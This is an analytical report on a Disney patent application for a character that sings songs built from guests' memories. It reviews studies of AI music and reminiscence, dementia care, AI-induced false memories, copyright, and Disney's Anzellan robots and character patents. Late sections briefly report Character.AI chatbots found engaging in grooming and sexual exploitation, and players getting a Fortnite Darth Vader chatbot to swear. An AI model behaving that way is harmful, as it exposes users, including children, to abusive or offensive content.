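Even familiar music has a mixed record in studies. The Music & Memory programme gives people with dementia personalised playlists. In a comparison of nursing homes covering 12,576 people, the homes that adopted the programme used less medication and had fewer behaviour problems. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* reports that a later randomised trial did not reproduce the benefit. The homes that adopted the programme may have done better because they were better run.

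### Early studies with AI

The study most often cited on generative AI and musical memories is *Exploring the Design of Generative AI in Supporting Music-based Reminiscence*, which Jin, Cai and colleagues presented in May 2024. They worked with ten people over 55 at a community centre in Hong Kong. Participants listened to an old song they had chosen, then told a chatbot based on GPT-4 about the memories the song brought back. The chatbot asked questions, and one man who remembered a Christmas in Korea with his girlfriend had to explain why he left. It also wrote up the stories and made pictures, but did not generate any music.

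Participants generally found the questions and pictures useful, and wanted them to be closer to their own lives. They were much less keen on other people's memories. An earlier version had a virtual DJ that shared what other listeners remembered when they heard the same song. One man dismissed these memories as "others' experiences that I do not care about".

This is a warning for Disney because claim 1 doesn't require the song to include any of the user's own memories. But people may be more patient with a beloved character than with an anonymous listener, and evidence from ten people in Hong Kong isn't enough to settle the question.

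In *Revisiting Your Memory* (2025), Kwon, Kim and colleagues tried to capture the feelings in a memory from brain activity. Nine young adults in South Korea each chose a memory with mixed emotions and a song that made it more vivid. They recalled the memory with their eyes closed while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain signals, and pressed keys whenever the feeling became positive or negative. Software learned to infer the sequence of feelings from the signals. AI models then made a video from the participant's sketch and description, and piano music from the chosen song. The mood of both the video and the music followed that sequence.

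Three days later, each participant watched this video and a second one whose moods were in random order. They pressed keys again to show the emotions they saw in each. These key presses correlated weakly with their original ones for the real video (0.265) and even more weakly for the shuffled one (0.095). Five of the nine participants thought the real video represented their memory better.

If one of those five had answered differently, the real video would have lost its majority. The key presses recorded which emotions people recognised in the videos, not whether the videos moved them. Both videos used the participant's own story and song, so the study tested the order of the moods and could not show whether personal content helps. The result still modestly supports one part of Disney's design, since it suggests that following the mood of a memory is better than getting it wrong.

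Newer studies are closer to what Disney's character would do. In *NoRe* (2025), people kept a journal for seven days and software turned their entries into music. They appreciated the music's emotional relevance, and many described it as deeply personal. However, they wanted to write about their feelings and chose their words with some care, while a theme park visitor may offer only one offhand sentence.

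The best example of an AI-assisted song stirring a memory comes from *Designing a Generative AI-Assisted Music Psychotherapy Tool for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (2026), in which a chatbot helped users write songs and then discussed them. One user's cheerful summer song about the sea brought back a day at the beach with their father. The user called the memory nostalgic but also sad, because they could not hear their father's voice well at the time. So a new song can bring back an old memory, though it may not be a happy one. In a companion study, *From Daily Song to Daily Self* (2026), the chatbot invites users to share difficulties only if they feel comfortable and lets them skip questions. That would be a sensible rule for Disney too.

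### Dementia care

Dementia care would be the most valuable use for a character that turns memories into songs. Carers already use photographs, objects or music to encourage people to talk about the past, a practice called reminiscence therapy. But many people have no photographs of the moments they most want to talk about.

Google's *Exploring AI's creative potential in dementia care* describes a project in which artists and researchers interviewed Edward, who has Alzheimer's disease, and used AI to make dreamlike pictures and videos of his stories. One shows him in his leather jacket, hitchhiking in Spain with a friend. The team revised the pictures until he was satisfied. But Google gives no measurements of his mood or memory, and one man's satisfaction is weak evidence.

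Burghelea (2025), in *Enhancing Collaborative Storytelling for People with Dementia through AI-Based Media Generation*, built a system much like Disney's. A person with dementia, a companion and a robot would write a story together, and the robot would then show a picture and play a song based on it. Burghelea tested the system only on four invented stories, with no patients. A carer had to generate each song by hand, because the available music generators ran on outside companies' servers and Burghelea did not want to send them patients' stories. Disney could avoid that problem by running its own model.

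Nobody seems to have published a trial that compares a personalised AI song with a familiar one, though a suitable design has existed for years. *Rapid Review of Interventions Designed to Enhance Personalised Care* includes a Spanish study from 2013 in which 20 people with Alzheimer's disease listened to familiar songs they had chosen and a matched group of 20 listened to unfamiliar ones. After three months, self-awareness had held steady or improved in the first group and declined on most measures in the second.

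An AI song about someone's memories would be unfamiliar at first, although its content would be familiar. Adding a third group that listened to new songs about their own lives would show whether familiar music or familiar content matters more. Until someone does that, it is reasonable to expect old favourites to work better. *The application of AI-assisted music therapy tools in mental health interventions*, a review from January 2026, calls much of the evidence on AI music in dementia care preliminary.

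### Could the song change the memory?

People partly rebuild a memory each time they recall it, and details from elsewhere can become part of it. *Remember You* (2026), a study of chatbots that imitate the dead, lists false memories among the risks of AI tools that help people remember.

In a classic 2002 experiment on this, the psychologists Kathryn Braun, Rhiannon Ellis and Elizabeth Loftus showed people an advertisement suggesting that, as children, they had shaken hands with Bugs Bunny at a Disney resort. Compared with people who saw a different advertisement, they became more confident that this had happened to them, although it could not have, because Bugs Bunny is a Warner Bros. character.

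AI can also give people false memories. In a 2024 experiment at MIT, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a set of images and later showed some of the participants altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited images reported about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again. In another experiment from the same laboratory, people watched a video of a robbery, then answered misleading questions from a chatbot that confirmed their wrong answers. Immediately afterward, they had more than three times as many false memories as people who answered no such questions.

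None of these experiments used songs, and the two from MIT tested memories of things people had just seen. A cherished memory may be harder to alter. But people play songs they like repeatedly, and repetition tends to make a false detail feel familiar. AI systems add such details quite often. In Burghelea's test, one picture in four had mistakes such as an extra person or a missing accessory.

For this reason, the indirect reading of claim 1 is safer than it first appears. If the character sings "My grandma's boat was old and blue", the boat is the character's, and the woman has no reason to add it to her own memories. If it sings "You held the rod", but her grandfather never let her touch it, in ten years she may remember holding it. For most families this would be a small and even pleasant error. It is more serious for someone with dementia, who may have no way to check. Edward's approval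 of each picture shows that he liked it, but isn't evidence that details such as the jacket were accurate.

### Who would own the song?

In the United States, quite possibly nobody would own most of an AI-generated song. US copyright protects only what a human creates, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The Copyright Office had applied the same principle to generative AI in a report that January. It concluded that with current tools, writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the result, because the software determines how the prompt is carried out. People keep the rights in their own words or music if these remain recognisable in the output, and they can own a creative arrangement or revision of AI material.

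How much of the character's song anyone owned would therefore depend on how Disney built the system:

| Part of the song | If a person wrote it | If software generated it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own phrases | The user, if they are original and she typed or agreed to record them | Does not apply |
| The character's memory | Disney, where its wording or distinctive details survive | Probably nobody |
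| The lyrics | Disney | Probably nobody |
| The tune | Disney | Probably nobody |

The user's share of the copyright would usually be tiny. Copyright does not cover facts, so the woman could not claim the fact that her grandfather took her fishing, and a plain sentence about it is probably too short and ordinary to protect. Telling the character a story would not make her the author of the song, just as telling it to a human songwriter would not.

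If software wrote both the words and the tune, a user could sing the song at a family gathering or put it on an album without Disney's permission, and so could a stranger who overheard it. Disney would still own the character, and an app's terms of use could restrict what the user did with the recording.

The music used to train the generator raises a separate legal question. Suno developed its latest models with Warner Music, BMG and Believe, and will retire its older ones under a settlement with Warner, according to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026). Disney could train on its own large music catalogue, although its contracts with songwriters and performers may limit this.

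Copyright therefore gives Disney a reason to pay writers to invent details such as the grandmother's boat and a composer to write the melody, even though software could produce these parts most cheaply. Doing so would put Disney in a better position to stop others from selling its character's songs.

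## Autumn 2026: Disney's AI characters and its tests with park guests

Disney has not shown a figure that can turn a guest's memory into a song, and it doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the application. The closest it has come is the Anzellans, three small Star Wars robots that it announced on 18 November 2026. They watch and listen to visitors and respond without an operator, but all their speech is prerecorded. Earlier that month, Disney received two patents for characters that would speak new lines. It has also tried generative AI with park guests, in souvenir photos at the Haunted Mansion.

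### How the Anzellans work

Walt Disney Imagineering, the division that designs Disney's parks, built three new Anzellan characters called Vilo Vele, Kado Bre'a and Jibu Bre'a. Anzellans are the Star Wars species of Babu Frik, a tiny alien in *The Rise of Skywalker*. The new characters' software runs on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Disney calls the characters a prototype.

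*Meet the Anzellans* (Moss, 2026), the announcement on Disney's website, describes all three figures turning at once when a visitor walks up. One talks in a mix of English and Anzellan, another blinks and tilts its head, and the third takes a long look before saying, "we have something special for you." Most Audio-Animatronics give the same performance whether or not anyone is there.

TechSpot's *Disney's new Star Wars robots use AI to react to guests* (2026) fills in some of the technical details. Together, the two accounts suggest this sequence:

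1. Hidden cameras and microphones in each figure pick up what people do and say, such as a wave or a greeting.
2. The figures send this data to AWS.
3. A fast model chooses an immediate reaction, such as eye contact with someone who has just arrived.
4. Larger, slower models consider the wider situation and plan a longer exchange.
5. The system selects a recording and plays it with an animation.

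The figures react to each other as well as to visitors, so one remark can set off all three.

Using both fast and slow models makes sense because, as TechSpot points out, a robot that reacts to a wave a second late spoils the illusion. A quick glance from the robot also gives the slower models time to work. Data normally takes only a few hundredths of a second to travel to a data centre in the same region and back, so the models probably cause most of the delay.

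In blooloop's *Disney unveils AI-powered robots that can interact with guests autonomously* (2026), Samira Panah Bakhtiar of AWS says that "the intelligence behind the Anzellans runs on AWS". Disney's announcement refers to "larger models" without naming them. Krol's TechRadar article, *‘Our most advanced Audio-Animatronics in the world’* (2026), lists Amazon Bedrock among its topics. Bedrock gives AWS customers access to large AI models from several companies, so one of the larger models may well be a language model, but the evidence for this is thin.

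Relying on remote servers has a drawback, because the figures need something to do when the connection fails, perhaps an ordinary fixed routine.

### Choosing lines and writing them

Moss writes that the Anzellans "decide for themselves what to say and how to move", but also that Imagineering's staff wrote every line of dialogue. The summary of Krol's article is "AI isn't writing the script". These statements are compatible because the software selects which of the staff's lines to use and when. Moss confirms later in the announcement that the system selects and plays "pre-recorded audio".

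TechSpot's claim that the AI never generates new movements either is probably too strong. To look a visitor in the eye, a figure has to turn its head towards wherever that person is standing, and no animator can set that angle in advance. Moss's phrase "dynamic animations" suggests that people design the movements and software adjusts them.

Recorded lines can still provide a lot of variety. If each of the three Anzellans had 100 lines and spoke once, they could produce a million combinations, though most would make no sense. Individual lines would repeat much sooner, as frequent players of Disney Research's trivia game discovered.

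The writing can also hide the system's limits. "We have something special for you" suits almost anything a visitor says, and when a line is partly in Anzellan, few people can tell whether it was a good answer. A song about someone's grandfather has to be much more specific.

### What a singing version would still need

The Anzellans already do some of what the 2023 application describes. The first column below follows the six steps of its claim 1.

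| Step in the song system | Closest ability of the Anzellans | What Disney would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| The character draws out a memory | Recorded lines, and microphones to hear the answer | A question about the past, and a way to follow a long reply |
| A model predicts the memory's features | Models interpret what visitors do and say | Labels for the people, places and feelings in a story |
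| The software finds matching features in the character's memories | Models choose a line that suits the situation | A store of the character's memories |
| The software sets a mood | Each figure has its own personality and manner | A mood that depends on the visitor's story |
| The software produces a composition | None | New words, and probably new music |
| The software provides the composition to the character | The figures play recorded audio with animation | A voice for new lyrics, and mouth movements to match |

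The first four additions look manageable. A recorded question is easy to add, and a current language model could pick out "grandfather", "fishing" and "lake" from a sentence without special training. Disney's writers know how to give a character a past. The fifth is a much bigger change, because software would write words that Disney had not approved.

A delay is less of a problem for a song than for a wave, because the character could fill a short wait with a recorded line such as "That reminds me of something."

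Disney could also avoid live composition by recording the songs in advance, if they were only about the character's own memories, as claim 1 allows. With 300 memories and three moods for each, it would need 900 recordings, or seven and a half hours of music at 30 seconds each. The woman who went fishing with her grandfather would then hear a prerecorded song about a grandmother's boat, with real singers and an approved script.

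This version would be a modest extension of the Anzellans. It might fall within claim 1 as Disney first wrote it, because the patent examiner compared the composing step to software that picks stored lyrics by their tags. But the songs would be less personal, and a family that came back with a similar story might get the same song.

### What visitors saw in Las Vegas

The Anzellans appeared before the public at AWS re:Invent, Amazon's cloud-computing conference, from 30 November to 4 December. In *I Saw Disney’s AI-Powered Star Wars Animatronics in Action at AWS re:Invent*, Vegvari (2026) called them impressive but preferred two of Disney's BDX droids, small walking robots also on show. One droid acknowledged Vegvari and jumped on command.

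The jump alone doesn't show that the droid understood a request. TechSpot notes that even Disney's most lifelike recent figures either follow set routines or have a hidden operator. For example, a handler controls the new Olaf robot with a Steam Deck, a handheld games console. Disney has ruled out a hidden operator only for the Anzellans.

Vegvari, a technology writer, liked that the Anzellans don't invent dialogue, because this stops them from mentioning things outside the Star Wars universe or saying something inappropriate. Disney's own thinking is probably similar. Moss describes the aim as characters that "surprise the guest, without surprising its creators or artists".

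A conference is also an easier place than a theme park for a robot that listens. Most people there are adults who came to see technology and will forgive a slow reply. In a park, the Anzellans would face excited children, background music and several people talking at once. Mishearing a greeting would matter little, though, if the robot replies by tilting its head.

### Live voices for costumed characters

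Disney has patented a system that would write dialogue for a costumed character, though it did not let software write the Anzellans' dialogue. Disney applied for the patent, "Artificial Intelligence Based Character-Specific Speech Generation", in May 2024 and received it on 3 November 2026. Young describes how the system would work, drawing on reports by two Disney fan sites.

A performer wears the costume, and microphones and other sensors pick up what guests say and do. A large language model generates a reply using a database that includes the character's personality, favourite words and catchphrases, and whether it is a hero, a villain or a sidekick. A second model turns the reply into speech in the character's voice, which plays through a hidden speaker while motors move the costume's face to match.

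The performer can't choose the words directly but controls the tone with facial expressions, which a camera or eye tracker inside the costume detects. A smile makes the delivery happy, a smirk makes it smug, and a frown makes it disappointed.

This would be a good way to handle one of the song system's harder problems, judging the guest's mood. A performer who hears that the grandfather died last spring knows not to grin. In Europe, however, using a camera to read an employee's face could come close to breaking the ban on emotion recognition at work, although using a smile as a control may not be the same as inferring how the employee feels.

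The patent application also allows a human editor to review replies. The editor could stop an offensive line, but would have to read each reply in a second or two to avoid an awkward pause. Reviewing a song would be easier, because people expect to wait a little for one.

Both designs can use a language model, keep a history of a guest's encounters with the character and set an emotional tone. Both also exclude details such as age, gender or race from that history. This exclusion could be standard wording from Disney's lawyers, so it is weak evidence that the same people worked on both designs. The inventors' names on the front pages would show whether they did.

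Unlike the system in the patent application, the one Young describes doesn't search the character's past for a matching memory. It does solve the problem of making new words sound like a particular character, which the song claims leave open. Disney could use the same kind of voice model for speech between songs, but singing would need a model that can also follow a melody.

The costume patent states that guests typically find interactions using recorded dialogue "lacking spontaneity and immersiveness". Fifteen days after receiving the patent, Disney unveiled three characters that speak only in recorded dialogue. Patent applications routinely criticize existing technology, and this complaint was over two years old by then, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. The Anzellans also play different recordings depending on what visitors do, which may be enough to make them seem spontaneous.

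### Training a model to stay in character

The second patent, US 12,792,969, covers a way of preparing a language model to play a character. Nebula reproduces its first claim, which goes through four stages:

1. The system trains a model on material about the character's world.
2. The model produces some sample conversation. The system uses this to train it to avoid "hallucinations", meaning made-up statements, or undesirable expressions.
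3. The model produces more samples. The system trains it again with these and with data on how the character interacts.
4. The model answers a scripted question, and the system scores the answer. If the score is good enough, the system approves the model for use with people. Otherwise, it trains the model further.

For Disney, a hallucination could be a false statement about a film as well as about the real world. A mermaid character who said she remembered learning to drive would be making this kind of error, even if the sentence were polite and well written. The 2023 claims don't include a check for such errors in the lyrics.

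Training a model on new material can weaken what it learned earlier, so it is risky to train for personality after training for good behaviour. A villain's model might learn contempt in the third stage and lose some of its restraint. The scripted question could catch this, but only if it is designed to provoke misbehaviour. Claim 1 requires one question and doesn't define a good score, though a sensible company would use thousands of questions.

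The patent has one inventor, who could be one of the seven on the song application, but the methods are different. The 2024 design puts much of the character into the model during training instead of keeping the character's past in a separate store. Claim 1 of the later patent does not include a guest's memories, a mood modifier or a song.

The two methods would work well together. A model trained this way could write lyrics in the character's style, while the store supplied the facts. The store would also be easier to correct, since Disney could delete a bad memory without retraining the model.

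A competitor could get around this patent in much the same way as the song patent, by describing the character in a general model's instructions. The result would fall outside claim 1 because it would involve no extra training.

### Ghost photos at the Haunted Mansion

PhotoPass, Disney's park photo service, has long sold "Magic Shots", pictures of guests with an added character or effect. In September 2026 it tested a Magic Shot at the Haunted Mansion in Florida that used generative AI to turn guests into ghosts. By 21 October it had resumed the test for a limited time, according to Mike (2026) in *Magic Shot Leveraging Generative AI Returns for Limited-Time Test at Haunted Mansion*.

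In one respect, this is closer to the song system than the Anzellans are, because it takes something personal from a guest and uses AI to make something new for that guest alone. Disney was therefore willing to show AI-generated material to paying visitors a month before it announced robots that can't generate any.

A ghost photo is much less risky than a song, though. Disney can check a still picture and discard a bad one before the guest sees it. The guest has posed for a photo, expects a trick, and doesn't have to tell a robot about a dead relative. No famous character says anything, either.

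The test drew criticism. *Bust?* (2026), an opinion piece that LaughingPlace published on 29 September, called on Disney's parks to stop using generative AI. Disney resumed the test three weeks later.

A reasonable argument against using generative AI for this job is that Disney's artists could draw a few dozen ghosts and ordinary software could fit guests' faces to them. The pictures would match the style of the ride, and people would have designed all of them. The argument is weaker for songs about memories, because nobody can write lyrics for every story in advance. But it supports the recorded version, in which a composer and singers make all the music and AI only chooses what to play.

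### Why Disney keeps control of the script

In September 2025 Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter to Character.AI, whose users could chat with AI versions of famous characters. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that Disney demanded an end to the unauthorised use of its characters and was more worried about lasting damage to its brand than about money. The letter cited research by two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, that had found chatbots on the platform engaging in "grooming and sexual exploitation".

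Disney has since reportedly bid for assets of the now-bankrupt Character.AI, but it is unclear whether the bid succeeded. Disney might want the technology for conversations in character, but it might also want to keep chatbots based on its characters away from another buyer. The bid is therefore poor evidence that Disney plans to use the technology in its parks.

Disney has let a famous character improvise at least once. In May 2025 the video game *Fortnite* added a Darth Vader who talked to players using Google's Gemini language model and an AI copy of James Earl Jones's voice. Players soon got the character to swear, and the game's publisher, Epic Games, quickly fixed the problem. The episode did Disney little harm, but Vader was swearing at adults in a shooting game, and it could be more serious if a princess swore at a four-year-old.

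Even a very low error rate would matter in a park. If a singing figure performed for 500 guests a day and one song in 10,000 contained something offensive, that would happen about once every 20 days, and somebody would probably film it. Limiting the figure to approved recordings would prevent obscene songs, although it could still choose a tactless one.

This suggests that Disney chose recorded lines for the Anzellans deliberately, not because it lacks the technology. Language models that can chat in character are easy to buy, and AWS sells access to several. If Disney introduces a character that makes up songs, it would probably start with a phone app rather than a robot in a crowded park. Disney can set an age limit on an app and withdraw a faulty version within minutes, and fewer people would see it go wrong.

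### From prototype to park

TechSpot reports that Disney has not committed to putting the Anzellans in a park, though its Star Wars: Galaxy's Edge area would be an obvious place for them. Moss calls them characters that guests can "one day meet".

Some of Imagineering's robots do leave the laboratory. The Walt Disney Company reported in 2025 that BDX droids had greeted guests at Disneyland and on the cruise ship Disney Wish, appeared on stage with the company's chief executive, and been given a part in a film. Because these walking droids chirp instead of talking, they can't say anything wrong, which makes them an easier product than a figure that discusses people's memories.

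Talking characters have a more mixed history. According to Young, Mickey Mouse spoke to guests at the Magic Kingdom with recorded lines for five years, until 2018. Dug, the dog from *Up*, now greets people at Disney's Animal Kingdom, also with recorded lines.

A success rate for Disney's patent filings would be hard to calculate because one attraction may use dozens of patents, and an idea from a robot patent may end up in a toy. Disney can also buy technology that it never patented, as it did for much of the Anzellans' software. On 4 November, *'Vibe Directing,' Hybrid Filmmaking and Robots* (Cheng, 2026) reported that startups at Disney's Accelerator Day had shown AI for automating theme-park tasks and making films. Disney could also get a song generator from a startup.

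The character-as-a-service patent gives a rough idea of the timescale. Disney applied for it in December 2016. Almost ten years later, Disney announced the Anzellans, which fit much of the patent's description but still lacked the free conversation that the inventors wanted. The same delay would put a prototype of the singing character in early 2033. But that is only one case, and much of the wait was for AI that could understand people well enough. Software that can write and sing a song is already on sale, so Disney could build the character much sooner if it were willing to let software write the words.
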